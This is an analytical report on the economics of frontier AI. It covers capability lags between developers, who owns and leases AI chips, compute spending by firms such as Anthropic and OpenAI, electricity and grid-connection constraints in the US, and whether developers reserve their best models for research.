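Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the next version, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind on cybersecurity. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Z.ai's own results look better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Developers can choose which test results to publish, so Epoch AI's figure is the better guide.

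For many deployers, another closed model is a more important rival to the leader than an open-weight model. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The two-point gap between the top two models is less than two months of progress at the recent rate, and Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering, by 167 to 164. OpenAI would therefore struggle to charge a software company much more than Anthropic does, even if open-weight models fell a year behind.

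### Whether the lead is growing

If AI speeds up research, a follower can fall further behind in ability even if it stays the same number of months behind the leader. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year. A follower four months behind then trails by 5 points. If progress triples to 45 points a year, the same four-month lag becomes a gap of 15 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

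| | At 15 points a year | At 45 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| If the lag stays at four months | 5 points behind | 15 points behind |
| If the gap stays at 5 points | 4 months behind | About 6 weeks behind |

A deployer that can wait four months would be no worse off than before, since it could then get today's best ability from another supplier. A bank whose competitors already had the new model would be in a weaker position, and the leader could charge it more. However, a gap three times as large in index points needn't be worth three times as much money.

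If progress sped up, the lag probably wouldn't shrink in proportion. If a follower still needed three months to train a model after learning how the leader did it, it would be at least 11 points behind at the faster rate. Followers could also use AI to speed up their own research, but Epoch AI notes that leaders can run more copies of better models, so the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

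A lead compounds if being ahead helps the leader get further ahead. The clearest sign would be a lag, measured in months, that kept growing on tests nobody had trained for while the leader's share of chips stayed the same. The increase in the lag from three months to four is weak evidence of compounding, because the gap in points grew by only about one, and Epoch AI's range for the newer gap, 7 to 11 points, includes the old one. AISI's cybersecurity results are evidence against compounding.

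A longer lag in 2027 would be hard to interpret, because Chinese developers are now losing access to chips as well as to American models. In November 2026 the United States began restricting the overseas data centres that rent them advanced chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all of that capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kyle Chan, whose testimony on China appears above, told VOA that measures against distillation would take effect sooner and mostly affect post-training, while limits on computing power would affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. If small updates slowed before flagship releases did, that would suggest distillation had mattered a good deal.

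A comparison between developers with similar numbers of chips would be more convincing. If one of them automated more of its research and then pulled steadily away from the others, its lead would probably be compounding. The September scores don't show this pattern, but they cover only released models. To check for it, outsiders would need to know when each developer finished its best internal model and how well it performed.

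## Who controls the chips that developers use

Two developers with the same number of chips can be in different positions. One may own its chips, while the other rents them from a competitor and has committed to paying for years, whether or not it needs them.

### Four ways to get chips

| Arrangement | Who can move chips from customers to research | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The owner, often a parent company | The owner |
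| Long lease | The developer | The developer, then its guarantors and lenders |
| Rental on demand | The developer, until the rental ends | The owner |
| A cloud company serves the developer's model | Usually the cloud company | Whichever of them pays for the chips |

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which also sells Google's own models to companies. DeepMind shares the other half with services such as content recommendations.

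A long lease can give a developer more freedom than that. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) quotes Anthropic's IPO prospectus, which describes the company's compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Anthropic can presumably move chips from serving customers to research without asking Amazon or Google. On-demand rental offers the same choice and lets the developer return chips it doesn't need, but the owner can raise the price or refuse to renew when the rental ends.

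In the fourth arrangement, a cloud company runs the developer's model and sells the answers to its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) warns that the developer may be unable to move these chips to research. It also describes two contracts. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips it used to serve OpenAI's models and gave OpenAI 20% of the revenue. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the chips that serve Claude through cloud companies, counts all the revenue as its own and pays the cloud companies a fee. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) calculates that the fee was about 16 cents per dollar of sales in 2025.

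Suppose customers spend $100 on answers that need $40 worth of chips. OpenAI would have received $20 under its old contract, while Anthropic would keep $44. If customers spent only $20 and the chips still cost $40, OpenAI would receive $4 and Microsoft would lose $24, while Anthropic would lose about $23. Anthropic's contract pays it more when customers spend a lot, but Anthropic takes on the risk of losses that OpenAI left to Microsoft.

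Reuters reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, or about $2.16 billion, came through Amazon and Google, which also supplied most of its chips. Epoch AI had estimated Anthropic's sales through cloud companies at about $1 billion, and inferred that these sales accounted for roughly 10% of its compute. The true share may be about twice that, since the reported sales are about twice Epoch's estimate.

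### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rented abroad.

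Epoch AI uses "owned" loosely. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that outside investors may own part of a data centre it credits to a technology company, and that lenders may have a claim on the chips. Owners also rent chips from one another. Meta has signed cloud deals with Google and CoreWeave, and Microsoft rents chips from smaller cloud companies and then rents them out.

Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates show how much compute the five leading developers used, regardless of who owned it. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory do the same number of calculations per second.

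| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is fairly solid. The company disclosed that its data centres could draw 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the mix of chip models Nvidia had been selling to estimate how many chips this represented. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives a very similar figure, 1.64 million.

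The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI has an obvious reason to understate a rival's capacity, but the memo's figure could also be too high, since Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI's analysis of two large Amazon sites suggests that these alone gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible. The range for DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips.

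In May, Epoch AI estimated that the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and put OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but new chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were working, and if it takes six months, only about 12 million were. The September estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher total and 51% of the lower one. It is therefore still more likely that they used less than half, but only slightly.

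### How fast the developers' share could grow

If developers' compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share of the world's compute grows by a third each year. A share of 25% becomes 33% after one year, 44% after two and 59% after three. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 18% and 24% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, depending on how long chips take to install.

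The world's compute may no longer be tripling each year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate. Developers couldn't then keep quadrupling their compute each year for long, because if they started with 25% of the total, they would need more than all of it within three years.

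AI developers' compute growth may be slowing too. OpenAI expects its data centres to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power capacity will have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Recently, OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled while its power tripled, because its chips improved. At that rate of improvement, 2.5 times the power might mean about 3.3 times the compute. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI's share would still rise by about a third a year.

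Large owners would be harder to avoid if developers needed a bigger share of the world's AI compute. Google owns about 25% of it. Developers that needed 20% of the total could do without Google by renting 27% of what everyone else owns. If they needed 59%, they would have to rent 79% of what everyone else owns, including many chips that other companies bought for their own use. As in the bargaining example with two compute owners, Google's leverage grows when developers run out of alternatives, even if its share stays the same.

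### How severe the shortage is

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with a model of a given size was growing 3.4-fold. Whether demand had already overtaken supply was much less certain. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second in answer to short requests, but only 500 million if each request included a very long document or a lot of computer code. Epoch AI estimated that software engineers could demand 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second if every engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as those at Apple or Meta.

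The gap has probably narrowed a little since then. By November, Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity to run AI agents had risen 4.6-fold in a year, still less than half the growth rate it had found for demand.

Rental prices are more direct evidence. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rents since January have risen 160% for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the older H100. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

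Estimates of rental prices depend a lot on how they are measured. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that cloud companies were advertising H100s for $3.53 an hour in mid-October, 29% more than customers were paying according to one index of actual deals. The shortage may also be easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply, although EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that one recent Nvidia chip became more expensive to rent and another became cheaper in the same week of November.

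Developers have also been rationing their products. Anthropic cut customers' quotas at busy times and said in its prospectus that demand has consistently exceeded the compute available. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record spending of nearly $700 billion a year on AI infrastructure wasn't enough to meet demand.

Anthropic could have served more customers if its researchers had used fewer chips. According to Tom's Hardware, at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and internal use. When Anthropic says it is short of compute, it means these internal uses leave too little for its customers.

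A shortage hurts some buyers more than others. According to UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years pay less than the market price until those contracts expire, when owners can charge them more. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that large companies buying chips can secure supplies through long-term agreements, while small cloud companies and start-ups may pay more.

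### What the big contracts show

Amazon and Anthropic have depended on each other. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for Trainium, the AI chip Amazon designs. Amazon's campus in Indiana had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, apparently all or nearly all for Anthropic. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic may have been using about 58% of all Trainium2 capacity. Amazon could have taken those chips back, but it would have struggled to find another customer for so many.

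Anthropic was in a much weaker position when it turned to SpaceX for compute in spring 2026. It agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025, and the money goes to a company that trains competing models.

Anthropic needed those chips partly because it had been cautious about ordering compute. In *The Compute Crunch*, Ojha quotes Amodei explaining that a data centre takes a year or two to build (and connecting it to the grid can add to the delay), so Anthropic has to order compute long before it knows how much it will earn. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that Amodei also accused unnamed competitors of taking too much risk. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in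 three months. Kim thinks underestimating demand will hurt Anthropic, and the SpaceX contract suggests it already has. But the caution would have looked wise if revenue had stayed flat.

OpenAI once relied mainly on Microsoft for compute but has since signed with more suppliers, most recently Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership, and OpenAI no longer gets a share of the revenue when Microsoft serves its models.

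Amazon and Google are still investing in Anthropic as well as supplying it with compute. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over seven to ten years. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and may add $20 billion, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. If Google invests the full $40 billion, its investment will equal about 35% of what Anthropic has promised to spend with it.

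These investments give Amazon and Google a reason to keep Anthropic supplied, since they would lose money as shareholders if it failed. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) notes that both companies also resell Claude and compete with it. According to Reuters, they can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, and Anthropic warns investors that conflicts of interest could reduce its access to compute.

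### How much independence money can buy

AI developers now have a lot of money. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's annualized revenue in August 2026 was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Their combined total was about $105 billion, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Anthropic's figure looks larger partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

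Anthropic has grown more slowly since then. It earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is 45% more than in the second quarter, but the annual rate of $67 billion is barely above what Anthropic had reportedly reached by the end of July.

Developers can also use outside financing to get chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic got nearly $50 billion of infrastructure financed with debt, under a plan it announced when it was earning less than $9 billion a year. For the chips, a company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy Google's AI chips (TPUs). It leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders.

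If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. It then has to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest part of that debt, and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't guarantee. On $24 billion, the difference comes to $660 million a year. Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of that difference, because the lenders without it are also repaid last.

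Anthropic rents the buildings from Fluidstack, a data centre company. Separate project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which Fluidstack will lease from them and provide to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack can't pay its rent.

Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit developers' compute in the near term. The arrangement also gives Anthropic more than a gigawatt of chips that it doesn't have to rent from a cloud company. But Anthropic still depends on Google, which designed the chips and guarantees the rent on the buildings.

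Anthropic has also made large commitments to spend on compute. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade and would owe about 80% of that regardless of how much compute it used. Tom's Hardware puts the total nearer $800 billion, but estimates of that size can include spending that Anthropic might be able to avoid, and the public prospectus does not disclose the total.

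Tom's Hardware estimates that the five contracts with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. That is about one and a half times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the five contracts for about 15 months at that rate.

A developer with bills like these can't credibly threaten to leave its suppliers, but the suppliers need its payments too. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the five largest chip owners would soon be investing more than their businesses bring in. If a large developer stopped paying, some of these owners could be left with debts and many idle chips.

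### Whether the profit goes to the model or the chips

There is an argument that chip ownership won't matter much in the long run. One owner's chips do much the same work as another's, and manufacturers can always make more, so competition should push rental prices down towards cost. A leading model is much harder to replace, so its developer should keep the lasting profit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models an automated economy this way. In its simulation, physical capital earns an ordinary competitive return, while the owners of AI's intellectual property collect about an eighth of the economy's output.

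Wossnig assumes this division and uses it to study taxes, so the model isn't evidence that developers will win. Restrepo assumes the opposite, that anyone with enough chips can use human-level AI.

Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so the chips are at least partly interchangeable. Its accounts show that it spent about $2 on compute for every dollar it earned in the first half of 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. One would expect such a fall if the profit came from the model.

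In the third quarter, however, Anthropic's compute bill rose to nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI, or just under 60 cents for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of the year, serving customers had taken only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, and most of the rest of the compute bill went on research. If Anthropic could cut that research without losing customers, it would keep most of the revenue from its models. But if rivals would then catch up within a few months, it has to keep renting chips to stay ahead, and the chip owners get a large part of the profit.

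## Whether electricity and grid access decide who can run AI

Owners of AI chips can't earn rent from them until the chips have electricity, and a large data centre may wait years for a grid connection. If electricity is the scarcest input, the company that can get a data centre running soonest gains leverage, even if it has no model and designs no chips.

### How a data centre gets power

A company that wants grid power for a large data centre applies to the local utility or the regional grid operator and joins a queue. Engineers study whether the existing power stations and lines can handle the extra demand. If they can't, the utility has to reinforce them, which may mean building new high-voltage transmission lines. The site also needs a *substation*, where transformers lower the voltage to a level the data centre can use.

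The studies alone can take years. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, wants to replace three full studies with a quicker screening and a single study. According to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026), PJM says the new process would take 12 months and should be twice as fast, which implies that the current one takes about two years. PJM expects to take the first applications in late November 2027, so the first results would arrive in late 2028, and construction would come after that.

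Construction time depends on what is already nearby. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* puts the wait for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, at up to seven years. SPP, another regional grid operator, offers a temporary service that customers can use for up to seven years, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). This suggests that some lines and substations take about that long to build.

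Some companies avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power, often from gas, but Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook* describes a multiyear backlog of orders for gas turbines. It also quotes an investor who says that building a gas plant now costs over $3,000 per kilowatt, up from about $1,000 a decade ago. An on-site plant also needs fuel, environmental permits and spare generators.

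A data centre can also be built beside an existing power plant. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation, and Large Load* (2026) explains that federal regulators have told PJM to create new services for such sites that agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid at certain times.

Having a power plant on site doesn't necessarily free a data centre from the grid's rules. PJM has proposed that a customer could subtract at most 50 megawatts of its own generation from its grid usage. A 1-gigawatt data centre with a 1-gigawatt plant would still count as a 950-megawatt customer, unless it qualified for an exemption. To escape such rules entirely, it would have to do without a grid connection. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) mentions one such off-grid project, a Chevron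 plant for Microsoft.

### Why speed matters more than price

A data centre that draws 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $440 million.

The chips cost far more than the electricity. The company described above, which was set up to buy chips for Anthropic, is borrowing $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of them and will lease them to Anthropic for five years. If we treat this as the price of exactly one gigawatt and spread it evenly over the lease, the chips cost $6.9 billion a year before interest, about 16 times as much as the electricity.

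| What happens at the 1-gigawatt site | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|
| The site shuts down for 1% of the time over five years | $345 million in idle chips |
| Electricity costs $100 per megawatt-hour instead of $50 for five years | $2.2 billion |
| The owner builds a gas plant at $3,000 per kilowatt | $3 billion, plus fuel |
| The chips wait a year for power | $6.9 billion in idle chips |

The owner would do better to pay double for electricity for five years than to leave the chips idle for four months. A gas plant would be worth building if it got the site running about five months sooner, even if the owner no longer needed it after connecting to the grid.

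A long delay needn't leave $34.5 billion worth of chips in a warehouse, because a careful owner wouldn't buy them years before it had power for them. But the owner would still lose rent, which at the usual $10 million to $15 million per megawatt comes to $10 billion to $15 billion a year for a gigawatt. That makes it easy to believe CSIS's claim that data centre companies care far more about how soon they can get power than about its price.

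Waiting for a grid connection is so expensive that a site should usually accept occasional power cuts if doing so lets it connect earlier. Cuts that shut a site for 1% of the time over five years would cost one twentieth as much as a year's delay. PJM's proposed services would connect customers earlier if they can reduce their usage within five minutes of an instruction. But a customer that failed to do so once would lose the service for 120 days, during which a gigawatt of idle chips would cost about $2.3 billion. A second failure would end the service for that customer.

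Some electricity services would suit an AI data centre badly. For example, SPP has proposed a service that cuts customers off whenever the local price rises above $25 per megawatt-hour, so a site where electricity usually costs $50 would hardly run.

Charging data centres for grid upgrades probably won't deter the large ones. Under another SPP proposal, customers across the region would pay no more than $25 million towards the upgrades for a 1-gigawatt site. If the upgrades cost $500 million, the site's owner would pay the other $475 million, which is less than 7% of one year's chip costs. Smaller companies may find it harder to pay, because grid operators also want deposits and financial guarantees long before a site earns anything.

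### Splitting inference between sites

Inference is easier to spread over several sites than a large training run. Ord argues that a shift towards inference at deployment would therefore make it less important to find a large amount of power in one location.

Smaller sites may also avoid some of the rules. In its 2026 orders on grid connections, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) defines a large user as one that needs at least 50 megawatts at a single site, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). A developer could run a gigawatt of inference at 21 sites of 48 megawatts each, and none would count as large. New York's grid operator has proposed counting sites within two miles of each other as one if they are also close together on the grid, which would stop a developer there from clustering the sites to avoid the rules.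 Ord points out that dispersed inference would make it harder for governments to oversee AI by watching the largest data centres.

Customers want answers at all hours, so a site that serves them needs power continuously. If the local grid runs short, the developer can send requests to another site, but only if that site has chips to spare. Keeping a tenth of a one-gigawatt site's chips in reserve costs about $690 million a year, more than the electricity bill for the whole site. A developer like Anthropic, which uses most of its compute for research, could instead pause some experiments, which would slow its research.

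Splitting inference across sites doesn't reduce the total power it needs. If a developer uses 500 megawatts for inference and then uses ten times as much compute on every answer, it needs 5 gigawatts, or more than a hundred 48-megawatt sites. Splitting inference therefore wouldn't help a region that is short of power stations. PJM's July 2026 auction for 2028/2029 generating capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). PJM also expects data centres to cause 30 of the 32 gigawatts of growth in its peak demand between 2024 and 2030.

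Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the world's AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. AI hardware gets about 40% more energy-efficient each year. If the world's AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, its power capacity has to grow about 1.8-fold a year, adding 24 gigawatts in the first year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecast slower growth in AI's energy demand, at about 1.6-fold a year.

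Even 1.6-fold growth is much faster than the International Energy Agency projects for data centres of all kinds. *The real bottleneck*, by fullmetalresearcher, gives the agency's figures as about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and 945 in 2030. The 2030 figure is equivalent to 108 gigawatts running all year. At 1.6-fold growth, AI data centres alone would reach that capacity during 2028. They don't run at full capacity constantly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that either the agency's projection is too low or AI's growth will slow.

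Developers may also learn to split training across sites. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt training run could use a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, although it thinks developers will build multi-gigawatt sites first. So far developers have kept finding power for bigger sites, and the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

### What American regulators can stop

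In June 2026, FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting large electricity users. The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. acts to accelerate power grid hook-ups for AI data centers* reports that the aim was to handle requests within 90 days. But Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) notes that the orders themselves didn't change any rules, and that the grid operators didn't propose most of their changes until November.

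FERC has also blocked a PJM proposal that would have required new large users to supply matching generation or risk losing power first in a shortage. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC thought this intruded on the states' powers and might be discriminatory. State regulators will have to decide who gets cut off first, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. A data centre in PJM's region therefore depends on decisions by its utility, PJM, FERC and the state.

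PJM also wants to buy the capacity that it failed to secure in July. FERC has put this on hold until the end of February 2027 while it considers, among other things, who should pay. PJM would pay power plants at most $555 per megawatt per day on average, or about $200 million a year for a gigawatt. Even a data centre that had to pay that price for its whole gigawatt would spend only about 3% of what its chips cost. Time is the harder problem, because the new plants wouldn't have to be running until 2032/2033.

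Texas has its own grid operator, ERCOT, which FERC's June orders didn't cover. In August 2026, ERCOT had requests to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*), more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. About 90% of the requests come from data centres, according to *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill* by Life:Powered, a group that campaigns on energy policy in Texas. If so, data centres were asking for about 14 times as much power as all the world's AI data centres could use at the end of 2025.

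Most of these projects will never be built. Life:Powered cites an estimate that Texas has about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres in operation and 4.7 gigawatts under construction. The chair of the state's utility regulator has said that much of the requested demand won't materialise. State law now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests, because a company can request power in several places and build in only one.

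On 3 August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered a halt to new connections until ERCOT had audited the projects. The halt applied only to data centres that wanted at least 75 megawatts from ERCOT's grid, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Those with their own power plants could go ahead. On 21 September, Abbott also paused environmental permits for data centres, including permits to build those plants, so companies could no longer avoid the state's restrictions by planning to generate their own power.

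The environmental pause lasted about eight weeks. KETR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that campaigners found the state had cleared some data centre construction permits during the pause. The first permit after it ended appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium when she takes office in January. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) said in early December that ERCOT planned to finish its audit by 10 December.

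These pauses did the least harm to companies that had built early. By September, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings at OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, or about 618 megawatts by Epoch AI's conversion. A moratorium on new sites could even help the owner of such a site by keeping competitors out.

### China and the Gulf

China's AI developers seem to lack chips more than electricity, since they depend partly on chips rented abroad. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* cites a 2025 Epoch AI study, which found that 75% of the computing power of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China. If China could get more advanced chips, its ability to build quickly would become much more valuable.

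The Gulf states have plenty of energy and money to invest, but they import their AI chips, so the United States has leverage over them through export controls. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt the Gulf's investment in AI, but probably wouldn't derail the worldwide expansion of AI compute.

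### Which shortage matters most

CSIS calls access to electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity, meaning the one that limits growth even if everything else is plentiful. Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than people think. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* says the shortage is local, because data centres grow faster than the grid around them, and the world as a whole isn't short of electricity. CSIS and Epoch AI could therefore both be partly right. A site in Virginia might wait seven years for power, while a company with enough money finds it in another state or buys turbines.

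The high price of renting chips could reflect a shortage of either chips or electricity, because rented chips already have power. To find out which is scarce, we would need to know whether chips are sitting unused for lack of electricity or buildings with power are partly empty for lack of chips.

Some evidence suggests that chips limit who can run AI more than electricity does. Chip sales are still growing fast, and companies would be unlikely to keep buying so many if they couldn't power them. The recent report of unsold Nvidia servers also described falling rents, and together these suggest weak demand more than a shortage of power.

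A memory shortage would have much the same effect as a chip shortage, since AI chips need memory to run large models, but it would give leverage to memory makers. Finance seems less likely to be the limit in the near term, as the borrowing for Anthropic's chips shows. It could become one if lenders began to doubt that data centres would get power on time.

The scarcest input could change quickly. Suppose chipmakers deliver enough chips in a year to use 24 gigawatts, but new sites have only 20 gigawatts of power. Chip owners then compete for sites, and site owners can raise their prices. If on-site gas plants add another 5 gigawatts, the sites have more power than the chips need, and site owners have to compete for chips.

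### Who gains leverage from a shortage of power

State regulators in much of the United States limit what utilities can charge, so a utility can't make a data centre pay the full value of its connection. Utilities can still demand terms that protect them and their other customers if a project fails. National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting With State* (2026) tells data centre companies in Texas to prepare for non-refundable payments, large financial guarantees and long contracts with minimum bills.

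Regulators and governors have more leverage because they can stop a project altogether. They can use it to make data centres pay for grid upgrades, save water or supply their own power. But a company that hasn't started building can often move its project to another state.

The owners of sites that already have power probably gain the most. SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt, at least $10 million more than the usual rent. A megawatt of electricity costs about $440,000 a year at the price used above, so the extra rent was more than 20 times the cost of the power. Not all of the extra rent was due to the shortage of electricity, since SpaceX was also offering finished buildings full of chips.

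A developer that builds its own power supply can avoid paying rents like these only if it also gets its own chips and buildings. It then depends on turbine makers and gas suppliers instead of a utility. If turbines take years to arrive, companies that ordered early will have an advantage that others can't quickly match by spending more.

A shortage of power can also help chipmakers. If the owner of a 1-gigawatt site can't get more electricity, it can add computing capacity only by using its power more efficiently. Suppose the site earns $13 billion a year, and new chips do 40% more work with the same power. If the rent for a given amount of computing stayed the same, the new chips would bring in another $5.2 billion a year, and Nvidia could capture much of that gain by charging more for the chips.

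## Whether developers keep their best models for themselves

A developer with chips and the electricity to run them can use them to sell answers to customers or to improve its next model. If research becomes a much better use of the chips, the developer may stop selling access to its best models, which would leave most deployers with little bargaining power.

### Selling answers or doing research

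A developer should use chips for research if it expects faster progress to earn more than serving customers would. Suppose some of its chips would earn $1 billion from customers over the next six months. If used for research instead, they would have a 50% chance of bringing its next model forward by a month, and that model would earn $1.5 billion a month more than the current one. The expected gain from research is $750 million, so the developer should use the chips to serve customers. If automated research let the same chips bring the model forward by two months, with the same odds, the expected gain would be $1.5 billion, and the developer should use them for research.

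Research is more attractive to a developer with a close rival, because a developer that falls behind also loses its existing customers. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over building better AI.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference for customers, or roughly 60% and 40% of the total. Epoch AI took these figures from press reports and calls them somewhat speculative. But their total of $6.8 billion is close to the $7.33 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure that year, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026).

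The table shows newer figures, which Tom's Hardware took or estimated from the prospectus.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

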